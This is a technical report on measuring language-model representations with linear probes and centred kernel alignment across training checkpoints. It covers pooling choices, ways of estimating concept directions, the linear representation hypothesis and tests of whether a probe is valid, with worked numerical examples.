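# Linear probes, concept directions and centred kernel alignment: measuring how a language model's representations change in training

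## Hidden states, checkpoints and activation matrices

Linear probes and centred kernel alignment (CKA) are two methods for studying a language model's activations, the numbers it computes while predicting the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test for a concept, such as whether a statement is true or a review is favourable. CKA measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same texts. Researchers can apply both methods to copies of a model saved at different points in its training to track how its internal workings change.

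### From tokens to hidden states

Most current language models are transformers, a design that dates from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one, called its embedding. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in one equation, here in words:

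state after layer 5 = state after layer 4 + attention output of layer 5 + feed-forward output of layer 5

A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector that the model holds for that token at that layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) defines it as the token's embedding plus the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. After the final layer, the model normalises the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives a probability for each possible next token.

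The additions only work if all these vectors have the same length, so a model has one fixed width *d*. This width was 512 in the original transformer and is several thousand in current models. In models that generate text, attention works in one direction, so a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and earlier ones. Within a sentence, only the state at the last word can therefore reflect the whole sentence.

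An activation matrix contains a model's hidden states at one layer for *n* texts, with one hidden state per text. Each hidden state is a row, so the matrix has *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the model's width. For 1,000 texts, a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096 produces a 1,000 by 4,096 matrix at each layer. Probes and CKA both take these matrices as input, so their results depend on how the matrices were built.

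### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the texts

Concepts are easier to read at some depths than at others. Sadeghi and Becker tested ten depths in three models, scoring how well a direction in hidden-state space separates true answers from false ones. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true answer scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUROC was 0.886 at one eighth of the depth, 0.960 a little before the middle and 0.937 at seven eighths. From three eighths of the depth upward, the AUROC varied by at most 0.04 for each model and concept they tried.

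*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin et al., 2025) found a similar advantage for the middle of the network on 32 tasks such as classification and clustering. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one, with average gains of 2 to 16%. The middle is therefore a reasonable default, but it isn't always best. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared three candidate layers of Llama-3.1-8B on a different set of concepts, and the model's final layer did best.

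Activations also differ in size between layers. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, found that typical activations in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model grow about eightfold from the early layers to the late ones. The differences between models can be much larger. Sadeghi and Becker put the average variance per dimension, among texts of the same class, at about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and at 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. A raw distance of 3 between two hidden states is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the layer and the model, and comparisons across layers or models need some form of rescaling.

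A text of 50 tokens has 50 hidden states at each layer, which the researcher has to reduce to a single row, a step called pooling. Last-token pooling keeps only the state at the final token, which can summarise everything before it (*Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, 2026). Mean pooling averages over all tokens, which dilutes a signal that appears at only a few of them. Max pooling takes the largest value in each dimension, which preserves a brief signal but makes the result more sensitive to outliers.

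The best rule seems to depend on where in a text the concept appears. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, averaging lowered the AUROC for truthfulness by 0.007 to 0.016. It raised the AUROC for sentiment by about as much, though none of those gains was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Sadeghi and Becker suggest the difference arises because sentiment is spread throughout a review rather than concentrated at its end.

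Agarwal's comparison is broader, covering 19 pooling rules, 17 concepts and three models. The best rule, which pools over windows of the text, reached a mean AUROC of 0.7799, against 0.7640 for the last token. The difference is small partly because the average includes six easy concepts on which every rule scored above 0.90. On six concepts of medium difficulty, the gap was 0.042 to 0.113.

The last token is also often a punctuation mark, and *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) warns that its state may then carry little of the signal a researcher wants. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that, in informal trials, last-token states showed the same patterns as averaged ones, but weaker. In a study of training, it matters most that the rule for selecting or averaging token states stays the same, since changing it partway through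 would look like a change in the model.

The choice of texts matters at least as much. Any difference between the texts can also appear in the rows of the matrix. If the favourable reviews in a sample are longer than the unfavourable ones, a classifier may learn to detect length rather than sentiment. Agarwal kept most passages between 300 and 500 tokens, used equal numbers with and without each concept, and took the passages for each concept from at least three kinds of source. For concepts that depend on particular words, such as hedging, she made the negative examples by removing or replacing those words in the positive ones.

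Reblitz-Richardson used minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in a single word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". These pairs rule out differences of topic, but a classifier that separates them may have found either a moral distinction or just a list of words. To compare two saved copies of a model, a researcher must also run the same texts through both in the same order, so that each row represents the same text in both matrices.

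### A worked example with four inputs

A few operations on these matrices recur throughout the rest of this report, and a matrix with four inputs and two dimensions is enough to show them.

| Input | Hidden state | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| A | (7, 7) | (2, 2) |
| B | (3, 3) | (−2, −2) |
| C | (6, 4) | (1, −1) |
| D | (4, 6) | (−1, 1) |

The inner product of two vectors multiplies them entry by entry and adds the results. For A and B, it is 7 × 3 + 7 × 3 = 42. It grows with the vectors' lengths and with how closely their directions agree.

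The cosine of two vectors is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. A and B have a cosine of exactly 1, and every pair among the four inputs has a cosine of at least 0.92, so all four look nearly alike by this measure.

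Centring subtracts each column's mean, which is 5 for both columns here. The inner product of A and B then becomes −8 and their cosine −1, while A and C are at right angles. The high cosines came entirely from the offset (5, 5) that all four inputs share, which does not affect how the inputs differ from one another.

Covariance measures how two columns vary together and is the average product of their centred entries. In the example it is 1.5, which is positive because inputs with a high first entry tend to have a high second entry too. The covariance of a column with itself is its variance, which is 2.5 for each column here. (Many programs divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which gives slightly larger values.) A *d* by *d* covariance matrix contains the covariances of all pairs of columns.

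Principal components are directions at right angles to one another, ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. The first component in the example is the diagonal through A and B, which accounts for 4 of the total variance of 5, or 80%. The diagonal through C and D accounts for the remaining 1. Researchers often keep only the leading components to shrink the matrix. For example, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) reduces hidden states to 64 dimensions before fitting its probes.

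Covariance compares columns, but we can also compare rows by putting the inner products between all pairs of centred inputs in an *n* by *n* matrix. The two matrices hold closely related information. For the four inputs, the inner-product matrix has two nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions), 16 and 4, which are the component variances 4 and 1 multiplied by the number of inputs. Skean and colleagues use the eigenvalues of an inner-product matrix to measure how far a layer compresses its inputs. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the inputs differ mainly along a few directions. The inner-product matrix is also the same size whatever the model's width, so it can be used to compare models of different widths.

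### Checkpoints and the stages of training

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns embeddings into predictions. A checkpoint is a copy of all the weights saved at one point during training. Developers save checkpoints mainly to resume training after a fault, but each one is also a working model, so a researcher can run texts through it and collect activation matrices.

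Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes answers that receive high rewards more likely.

The sequence that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe for the Allen Institute for AI's models shows how these stages fit together in practice:

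| Stage of Olmo 3 | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, code and scientific papers |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering |
| Long-context extension | 50 or 100 billion tokens, with many long documents |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example prompts with good responses |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of responses, one better than the other |
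| Reinforcement learning | The model's own answers, many of them with an automatic check for correctness |

Ettinger and colleagues also trained versions by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model (the result of the first three stages). Researchers can use these versions to study the effect of reinforcement learning without fine-tuning in between.

Until 2023 few outsiders could follow a model through training, because most developers released only the final weights. Studies of training dynamics relied largely on private models. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted the checkpoints available for every model in each public suite of the time and found 2 for OPT, 8 for BLOOM and 30 for GPT-Neo. Their own suite has 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 models, which come in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with two versions of each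 size. The first checkpoint is the untrained model, the next ten are from steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, when change is fastest, and the rest are at intervals of 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

Within each version, models of all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. A researcher can therefore compare a small and a large model at the same step, knowing that their training texts were identical, and can look up which texts either model processed between two checkpoints.

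Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) followed with *LLM360*, which released Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, with 360 checkpoints. They argued that Pythia, trained on 300 billion tokens, no longer resembled current practice, and trained Amber on about 1.3 trillion. *LLM360 K2* (2025) later extended the project to 65 billion parameters. The first *OLMo* (2024) release included more than 500 checkpoints, and Olmo 3 provides checkpoints from every stage of training at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Having checkpoints from every stage matters for research on fine-tuning, because comparing only the base model with the finished assistant does not show which stage caused a change. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists separate public checkpoints of OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and at the end of training.

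Researchers often use only some of the available checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) covers all 154 checkpoints of the smallest Pythia model but only 20 for the larger ones. The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely a study can measure the duration of a change. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a change that happens within ten steps looks the same as one that takes 900.

Running a set of texts through a series of checkpoints produces a series of activation matrices. Researchers studying training often ask two questions about these matrices. The first is whether a simple classifier can read a given concept from the activations at some checkpoint. Linear probes test this by fitting a classifier to the labelled rows of an activation matrix. The second is whether the arrangement of the inputs, meaning which texts lie close together and which far apart, has changed between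 two checkpoints. CKA measures this by comparing the inner products between inputs at one checkpoint with those at the other.

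## How a linear probe finds a concept direction

Fitting a linear probe produces a score and a vector of weights. The score measures how well the probe predicts the concept from the hidden states, and many studies treat the vector as the concept's direction in hidden-state space. The score is fairly easy to interpret, but the vector is harder because several reasonable methods give different directions for the same hidden states.

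### Origins in image recognition

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed the method for networks that classify images. Such a network ends with a linear classifier, so training pushes the last layer towards features that a linear classifier can separate. To find out how well a linear classifier would do on the earlier layers, Alain and Bengio attached a separate one to each layer, trained it to predict the image's class, and kept this training from changing the network. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once.

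In ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs, the probes misclassified 99% of held-out images at the input, 94% after the first of sixteen blocks of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The decline was almost perfectly steady, although the training objective applies only to the network's final output.

Each layer computes its features from the layer before, so it can rearrange or lose information about the image but can't add any. The raw pixels contain everything needed to recognise a lion, but in a form that a linear classifier can't use. A probe's score therefore measures how accessible a concept is to a linear classifier, and a low score doesn't show that the information is missing.

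Alain and Bengio also fitted probes to a small digit-recognition network before training it. Its random features were enough to reduce the error from 8% to 2%. A probe may therefore do well at an early checkpoint even if the model has learned nothing about the concept, so a study of training needs the untrained model's score as a baseline.

### Training a probe step by step

Researchers use much the same procedure on language models. For example, in *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained probes for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters.

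The researchers built contrasting examples using short passages from old books as templates. For each passage, a language model wrote two new texts with the same structure, one with the concept and one without. In one pair for ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers, while Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. A second prompted model then labelled every text, and the researchers kept only pairs with opposite labels. The number of texts kept per concept ranged from 8,296 for investigation to 15,350 for envy. The labelling model had to agree with human labels on more than 90% of at least 360 texts, so some of the remaining labels are probably wrong, and differences of one or two percentage points in a probe's accuracy may mean little.

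Next, they ran every text through each model and saved a hidden state from every layer, either taken from the last token or averaged over all tokens. They used 70% of the texts to fit the probes, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

The usual probe for a concept that is either present or absent is logistic regression. For a hidden state *h*, it computes the probability that the concept is present:

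p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here *w* has one weight for each dimension of the hidden state, and *b* is a single number that shifts the threshold. The probability is exactly 0.5 where *w · h + b* is zero. These points form a flat boundary at right angles to *w*. Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that minimise

average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where *y* is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others. The first part, the cross-entropy, punishes confident mistakes: a text with the concept adds 0.11 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1. The second part is a penalty on large weights, and the researcher sets its strength, λ, usually by trying several values on the validation texts. The loss is convex, which means that it has no false minima in which the fitting could get stuck.

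The penalty matters because hidden states have many dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and no more than 4,097 texts, a linear classifier can almost always fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones. Alain and Bengio warned that a probe's score would then be meaningless. Another precaution is to reduce the number of dimensions first. Abdelwahab and colleagues' probe for ambition at layer 15 of Llama-3-8B was 80% accurate with 80 principal components and 91% accurate with all 4,096 dimensions.

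For a concept with degrees, such as the year in which an event took place, researchers often use ridge regression. It minimises the average of (*y − w · h − b*)² plus the same penalty, and the solution has a direct formula:

w = (C + λI)⁻¹ c

*C* is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, *I* is the identity matrix, and *c* lists each dimension's covariance with *y*. Ridge regression also works for two classes if the researcher codes them as 0 and 1.

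### Accuracy, AUROC and the curve over layers

Accuracy is the share of held-out texts that the probe classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold as well as the direction, and it can be misleading when one class is much more common. For example, if 90% of texts lack the concept, a probe that labels every text "absent" is 90% accurate. Unlike accuracy, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

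Suppose three texts with the concept have scores (values of *w · h + b*) of 2, 1 and −0.5, and three texts without it have scores of 0.5, −1 and −1.5. With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies four of the six correctly, an accuracy of 67%. There are nine ways to pair a text with the concept and a text without it, and the text with the concept scores higher in eight of them, so the AUROC is 0.89. Now suppose that further training lowers all six scores by 2.5. Every text falls below the threshold and accuracy drops to 50%, but the AUROC is still 0.89. A researcher who applies an old probe to a new checkpoint can therefore use accuracy and AUROC together to distinguish a shift that all texts share from a loss of separation.

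Fitting a probe at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. For ambition in Llama-3-8B, with last-token states, Abdelwahab and colleagues found an accuracy close to 50% for the embeddings, 81% at layer 1, 91% at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. Accuracy starts low because the embedding of a final full stop is the same whatever precedes it. With averaged states, the accuracy for the embeddings was already 87%. So a probe can identify ambition in these short texts largely from which words appear, and the model's processing adds much less than the rise from 50% to 92% suggests.

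Choosing the best layer from such a curve and reporting its score on the same texts makes the probe look better than it is, because the highest of 32 noisy scores is partly due to luck. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* by choosing the layer on validation data and reporting its accuracy on separate test data. They gave the score of the layer that did best on the test data only as an upper bound.

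### What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in hidden-state space. Elhage and colleagues popularised the term in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and found that these papers don't always mean the same thing by it.

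People use this name for at least three claims. One example of a concept is gender, which is the only difference between paired texts such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

- A linear probe can read the concept: some *w* and *b* exist for which *w · h + b* predicts the gender with an acceptably low error.
- The concept has one direction: in every such pair, the second hidden state minus the first is a positive multiple of the same vector.
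- Adding a vector changes the concept: with some vector added to its hidden state, the model continues a text about a man as if it were about a woman, and its treatment of unrelated concepts stays the same.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proved how these claims are related at the model's output. The model scores each possible next token by the inner product of the final, normalised hidden state with that token's row in the output matrix. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "queen" and "king" is the difference between their scores, so it equals the inner product of the hidden state with a single vector, the "queen" row minus the "king" row. If the row differences for "woman" and "man", "actress" and "actor" and so on are all positive multiples of one vector *g*, then the inner product of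 the hidden state with *g* gives the log ratio for every pair, up to a positive factor. One shared direction is therefore enough to make the concept linearly readable at the output.

Changing a concept may require a different vector from the one used to read it. Adding a vector *s* to the hidden state shifts the balance between "queen" and "king" in proportion to *s · g*, where *g* is the vector used to read gender. To leave the choice between English and French unaffected, *s* must also be at right angles to the vector used to read language. The vector *g* may not meet this condition, so a vector that changes only gender is generally different from *g*.

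A successful probe also does not show that a concept has one direction. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes this point about image models, where a classifier may separate a concept's values even though no consistent direction leads from one value to another. In a well-known case from language models, Lee and colleagues report that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle.

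If a model represents the days of the week as seven points spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six, so seven linear probes, one for each day, could all be perfectly accurate. But the concept occupies a plane, and no single direction in it represents the day, because each step from one day to the next points in a different direction. The step from Thursday to Friday is rotated 154 degrees from the step from Monday to Tuesday, so a vector that moves Monday forward would move Thursday almost backwards.

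Lee and colleagues list other exceptions. Several models arrange numbers in a spiral when they do addition, and some small recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells. In two models, researchers could use a linear map to recover common relations, such as country to capital, but not rare ones, such as company to chief executive.

These cases refute the strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, but no counterexample can refute the weak version, that some are. Lee and colleagues therefore propose stating the hypothesis for one case at a time. The researcher specifies the model, the layer, the concept, the distribution of texts, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The concept is linearly represented if some linear function of the hidden states has an expected error of at most ε. With ε = 0.1 and the share of wrong labels as the error, this means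 that a linear probe can reach 90% accuracy. Testing whether the model also uses the representation requires an intervention.

A linear probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is defined. Nanda and colleagues (2023) probed a small model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. When they relabelled the pieces as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth layer. The model represented the board linearly, but from the perspective of the player whose turn it was.

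### Ways to compute a direction

If a concept has a direction, researchers can estimate it in several ways. In the table, *m₁* is the mean hidden state of inputs with the concept, *m₀* is the mean hidden state of inputs without it, and *S* is the within-class covariance matrix.

| Method | Direction |
|---|---|
| Difference of means | m₁ − m₀ |
| Linear discriminant | S⁻¹(m₁ − m₀) |
| Logistic regression | the w that minimises the penalised cross-entropy |
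| First principal component of paired differences | the unit vector u along which the centred differences h₁ − h₀ vary most |
| Normalised paired differences | the sum of (h₁ − h₀) / ‖h₁ − h₀‖ over all pairs |

The difference of means ignores how widely the inputs in each class are spread. The linear discriminant gives less weight to directions in which inputs of the same class vary a lot. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the linear discriminant is the best possible classifier, and as the number of texts grows, logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same direction.

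*S* is hard to estimate. With 4,096 dimensions it has more than 8 million distinct entries, and a few thousand texts are not enough to determine them. A common remedy replaces *S* with *S + λI*, which has the same effect on the direction as the penalty in ridge regression. As λ grows, the probe's direction turns towards the difference of means. A heavily penalised probe may therefore closely match the difference of means just because of the penalty.

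The principal-component method finds the direction along which the differences between paired inputs vary most. A principal component has no natural sign, so the researcher must use labelled examples to decide which end represents the concept. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a trade-off between this method and the difference of means. If length or formatting varies more than the concept does, the first component captures that variation instead of the concept. The difference of means retains the concept but also includes anything else that differs on average between the two classes.

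Centring the differences makes the first risk worse. If each difference is the representation of the input with the concept minus that of the input without it, centring subtracts the difference of means, which is usually the best evidence of the concept. This leaves only the variation between pairs.

*Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) proposes the last method in the table. The method divides each paired difference by its length before adding the differences up, so a few very large ones can't dominate the result.

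### Why the best classifier can point away from the concept

A small example shows how far these methods can disagree. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions, and inputs with and without the concept are equally common. Inputs without the concept have a mean of (0, 0), and inputs with it have a mean of (1, 0). Within each class, the states follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1 in each dimension and a covariance of 0.9 between the two:

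S = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The difference of means is (1, 0), so the concept affects only the first dimension. The linear discriminant is

S⁻¹(1, 0) = (1, −0.9) / 0.19

Only the direction matters, so we can drop the factor of 0.19. The best classifier's weights are proportional to (1, −0.9), about 42 degrees from the difference of means.

The second dimension has the same average in both classes, so it is useless as a classifier by itself, but it shares most of its random variation with the first dimension. Subtracting 0.9 times the second dimension from the first cancels much of this noise. The variance falls from 1 to 0.19, while the distance between the class means stays at 1. The means are now 2.29 standard deviations apart, up from 1.

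The table gives results for four of the methods. Ridge regression uses λ = 1, and the principal component method uses pairs drawn at random from the two classes.

| Method | Direction | Angle to the difference of means | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant | (1, −0.9) | 42° | 87% | 0.95 |
| Ridge regression | (2, −0.9) | 24° | 79% | 0.87 |
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 69% | 0.76 |
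| First principal component of centred differences | (1, 1) | 45° on the other side | 60% | 0.64 |

The principal component does worst because it follows the noise the two dimensions share. With carefully matched pairs, much of this noise would be the same in both members and would cancel in the difference, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the pairs.

Haufe and colleagues described the problem in 2014 for researchers who decode brain recordings. They distinguished a filter, which is the set of weights that best extracts a signal, from a pattern, which shows how the signal appears in the measurements. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* gives their formula for turning one into the other:

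pattern = covariance of the inputs × filter

In the example, multiplying *S* by (1, −0.9) gives (0.19, 0), which points along the difference of means. Using the covariance of all inputs instead of the covariance within each class gives the same direction.

*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* describes a more extreme case. One measurement is the target minus some noise, and the other is the noise alone. Their sum equals the target, so the best classifier gives them equal weights, even though the second is unrelated to the target. The covariance between the second measurement and the prediction is zero, so the pattern correctly excludes it.

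The filter is the better choice for only detecting a concept because it is more accurate, but the pattern or the difference of means better describes how hidden states differ when the concept is present. This distinction is especially important in studies of training. Suppose the covariance in the example fell from 0.9 to 0 between two checkpoints while both class means stayed the same. The best classifier's weights would turn by 42 degrees and its accuracy would fall from 87% to 69%, even though the concept's average effect on the hidden states hadn't changed. Reporting the difference of means alongside the probe's weights would show that this effect had stayed the same.

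### Why the choice of inner product matters

The 42-degree angle depends on the choice of inner product, and the ordinary one treats every dimension as equally important. Park and colleagues showed that next-token training doesn't justify this choice, because a model's predictions depend only on inner products between final hidden states and rows of the output matrix. We could double the first entry of every final state and halve the first entry of every row without changing any predictions. But the final-state vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, would become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

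Directions found by different methods also respond differently to such a change. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, note that a difference of means is a displacement between hidden states, while a probe's weights are a function applied to them. If we double the first dimension in the two-dimensional example, the difference of means becomes (2, 0), but the best weights become proportional to (0.5, −0.9), because the first weight must halve to give the same scores. The classifier is as accurate as before, but the angle between its weights and the difference of means grows from 42 to 61 degrees.

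Yao and colleagues conclude that a cosine between probe weights and a difference of means has no meaning until the researcher chooses an inner product. The choice also affects the estimates, because principal components and penalties on the size of the weights both depend on the scale of each dimension. The difference of means is an exception, since computing it doesn't require an inner product.

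Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product so that concepts which can vary independently, such as gender and language, are at right angles. They call this a causal inner product, and estimate it from the covariance of the rows of the output matrix, taken over the whole vocabulary:

⟨u, v⟩ = u · Cov⁻¹ v

With this inner product, multiplying the vector used to read a concept by Cov⁻¹ gives the vector used to change it. Similarly, the linear discriminant is the difference of means multiplied by *S⁻¹*. If we rescale the hidden states so that *S* becomes the identity matrix, the two directions in the example coincide.

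Park, Choe and Veitch tested the idea on LLaMA-2, using word pairs from a dataset of analogies. The differences between matched words were closer to parallel with the estimated concept direction than the differences between random words were, which supports the claim of a shared direction. The evidence that independent concepts lie at right angles is weaker. Lee and colleagues note that random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles, and that rescaling by the covariance can produce the same result for concepts that aren't independent.

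The approach is also limited because it relies on pairs of single tokens, as Nguyen and Leng point out, and many concepts have no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. later extended the method to concepts such as "is an animal" and estimated vectors for more than 900 of them.

A larger gap is that the theory covers only the last layer. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) also covers only that layer. It traces linear structure to the way models learn to predict the next token. Most experiments, however, find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. Isha Agarwal, Navani and Barez (2025), for example, tested six concepts, including sycophancy and refusal, and got the best results at the 15th layer of a 28-layer model. Lee and colleagues consider this mismatch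 an open problem.

Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights, so the angles inside it are facts about that model even if other weights would give the same predictions. But they argue that a researcher must show that the angles are stable across training runs before drawing any wider conclusion. An angle between directions from two checkpoints can also change just because training has rescaled some dimensions. Reporting the angle both before and after rescaling the hidden states would show how much it depends on the choice of scale.

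### How the methods compare on real models

Ribeiro and colleagues compared the difference of means with the first principal component on a practical task, choosing the one correct program among four candidates. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and BigCodeBench. The difference of means did better on both sets. On BigCodeBench, its best version averaged the hidden states over the program's tokens and reached 71 to 77% accuracy across the four models, compared with 25% for guessing.

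Other choices often mattered more than the method. On BigCodeBench, the method accounted for 14% of the variance in accuracy, while the choice between the last token and the average accounted for 20%. On HumanEval, the method accounted for only 3% and the model for 51%. The last token did better than the average on that benchmark. Ribeiro and colleagues also built pairs of programs that differed only in an inserted bug, expecting a cleaner direction. On BigCodeBench, the direction separated these pairs well but did not carry over to the original task of ranking candidate programs. Closely matched pairs remove irrelevant differences, but they may narrow the concept to one kind of example.

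In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) estimated directions for many concepts at once. Their data consist of hierarchies in five domains. In one, Osaka belongs to Japan, Japan to Eastern Asia, and Eastern Asia to Asia. They used only items that the model placed correctly when asked. For each category they computed a direction in an intermediate layer, then assigned a new item to the category whose direction had the largest inner product with the item's hidden state. To test generalisation, they held out whole branches, fitting on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and testing on places in Asia and Africa.

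They compared three methods. The simplest uses the average hidden state of a category's members. The second is a linear support vector machine, a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Their own method first approximates, with a linear map, how the model gets from an item to its category, and then runs the map backwards from the category to find a direction among the items. The accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

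| Domain | Category average | Support vector machine | Reversed linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 |

The advantage of the reversed map is probably larger than the table suggests, because Sakata and colleagues had to train the support vector machine on part of the test data. The category average method doesn't subtract the average of the other inputs, so any offset that all hidden states share becomes part of every category's direction and can favour some categories over others. Its low scores therefore don't count against the difference of means, which does subtract that average.

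The reversed map worked best with 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose hidden states have 3,000 to 5,000. Each category had its own direction, but representing the whole hierarchy required a subspace, which differed between domains. A study of how such a hierarchy changes in training would have to track the whole subspace, because one category's direction could stay fixed while the others changed.

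## Testing whether a probe has found the concept

Researchers often infer from a probe's high accuracy that training made a concept linearly readable. This inference depends on four premises, any of which can be false even when the accuracy is high.

| Premise | Rival explanation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The accuracy comes from the hidden states | The probe has enough capacity to memorise the labels | Held-out texts, control tasks, description length |
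| The probe responds to the concept | It responds to words, length or format that accompany the concept | Word-based baselines, minimal pairs, new kinds of text |
| Training made the concept readable | The architecture passes on enough of the input by itself | The same probe on an untrained model |
| The direction keeps its meaning in other contexts | Its meaning depends on the preceding text | The same questions after different conversations |

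### The probe's own capacity

Hidden states have so many dimensions that a linear probe can fit even coin-toss labels when there are few texts. With 500 texts and 4,096 dimensions, a perfect fit only requires solving 500 linear equations, one per text, with 4,097 unknowns. Adding texts helps only slowly. Even with 8,194 texts, twice the number of unknowns, a linear probe can separate half of all possible labellings.

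Held-out texts expose this kind of fit, because a probe that has memorised coin tosses is right only about half the time on new texts. The test set has to be fairly large, however, because with 100 texts a worthless probe still reaches 60% or more about 3% of the time. The test texts also mustn't be near-copies of the training texts. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes a probe that identifies which of nine sentences the researchers had injected into a model's hidden states. In one experiment, they kept all trials that used the same passage in the same part of the data, so the probe was never tested on a passage it had seen in training.

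Even a good held-out score can come from memorisation. Words recur, so a probe with enough examples can learn each word's usual label, which will also work on new texts. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained a probe on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb.

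For the control task, Hewitt and Liang gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn with about the same frequencies as the real tags, and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, were as follows:

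| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags. The probe with the large hidden layer beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real tags may come from extra capacity. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Dropout, which switches off random units during fitting, was then the most popular way to regularise a probe, but it did not help the probes with hidden layers on this task.

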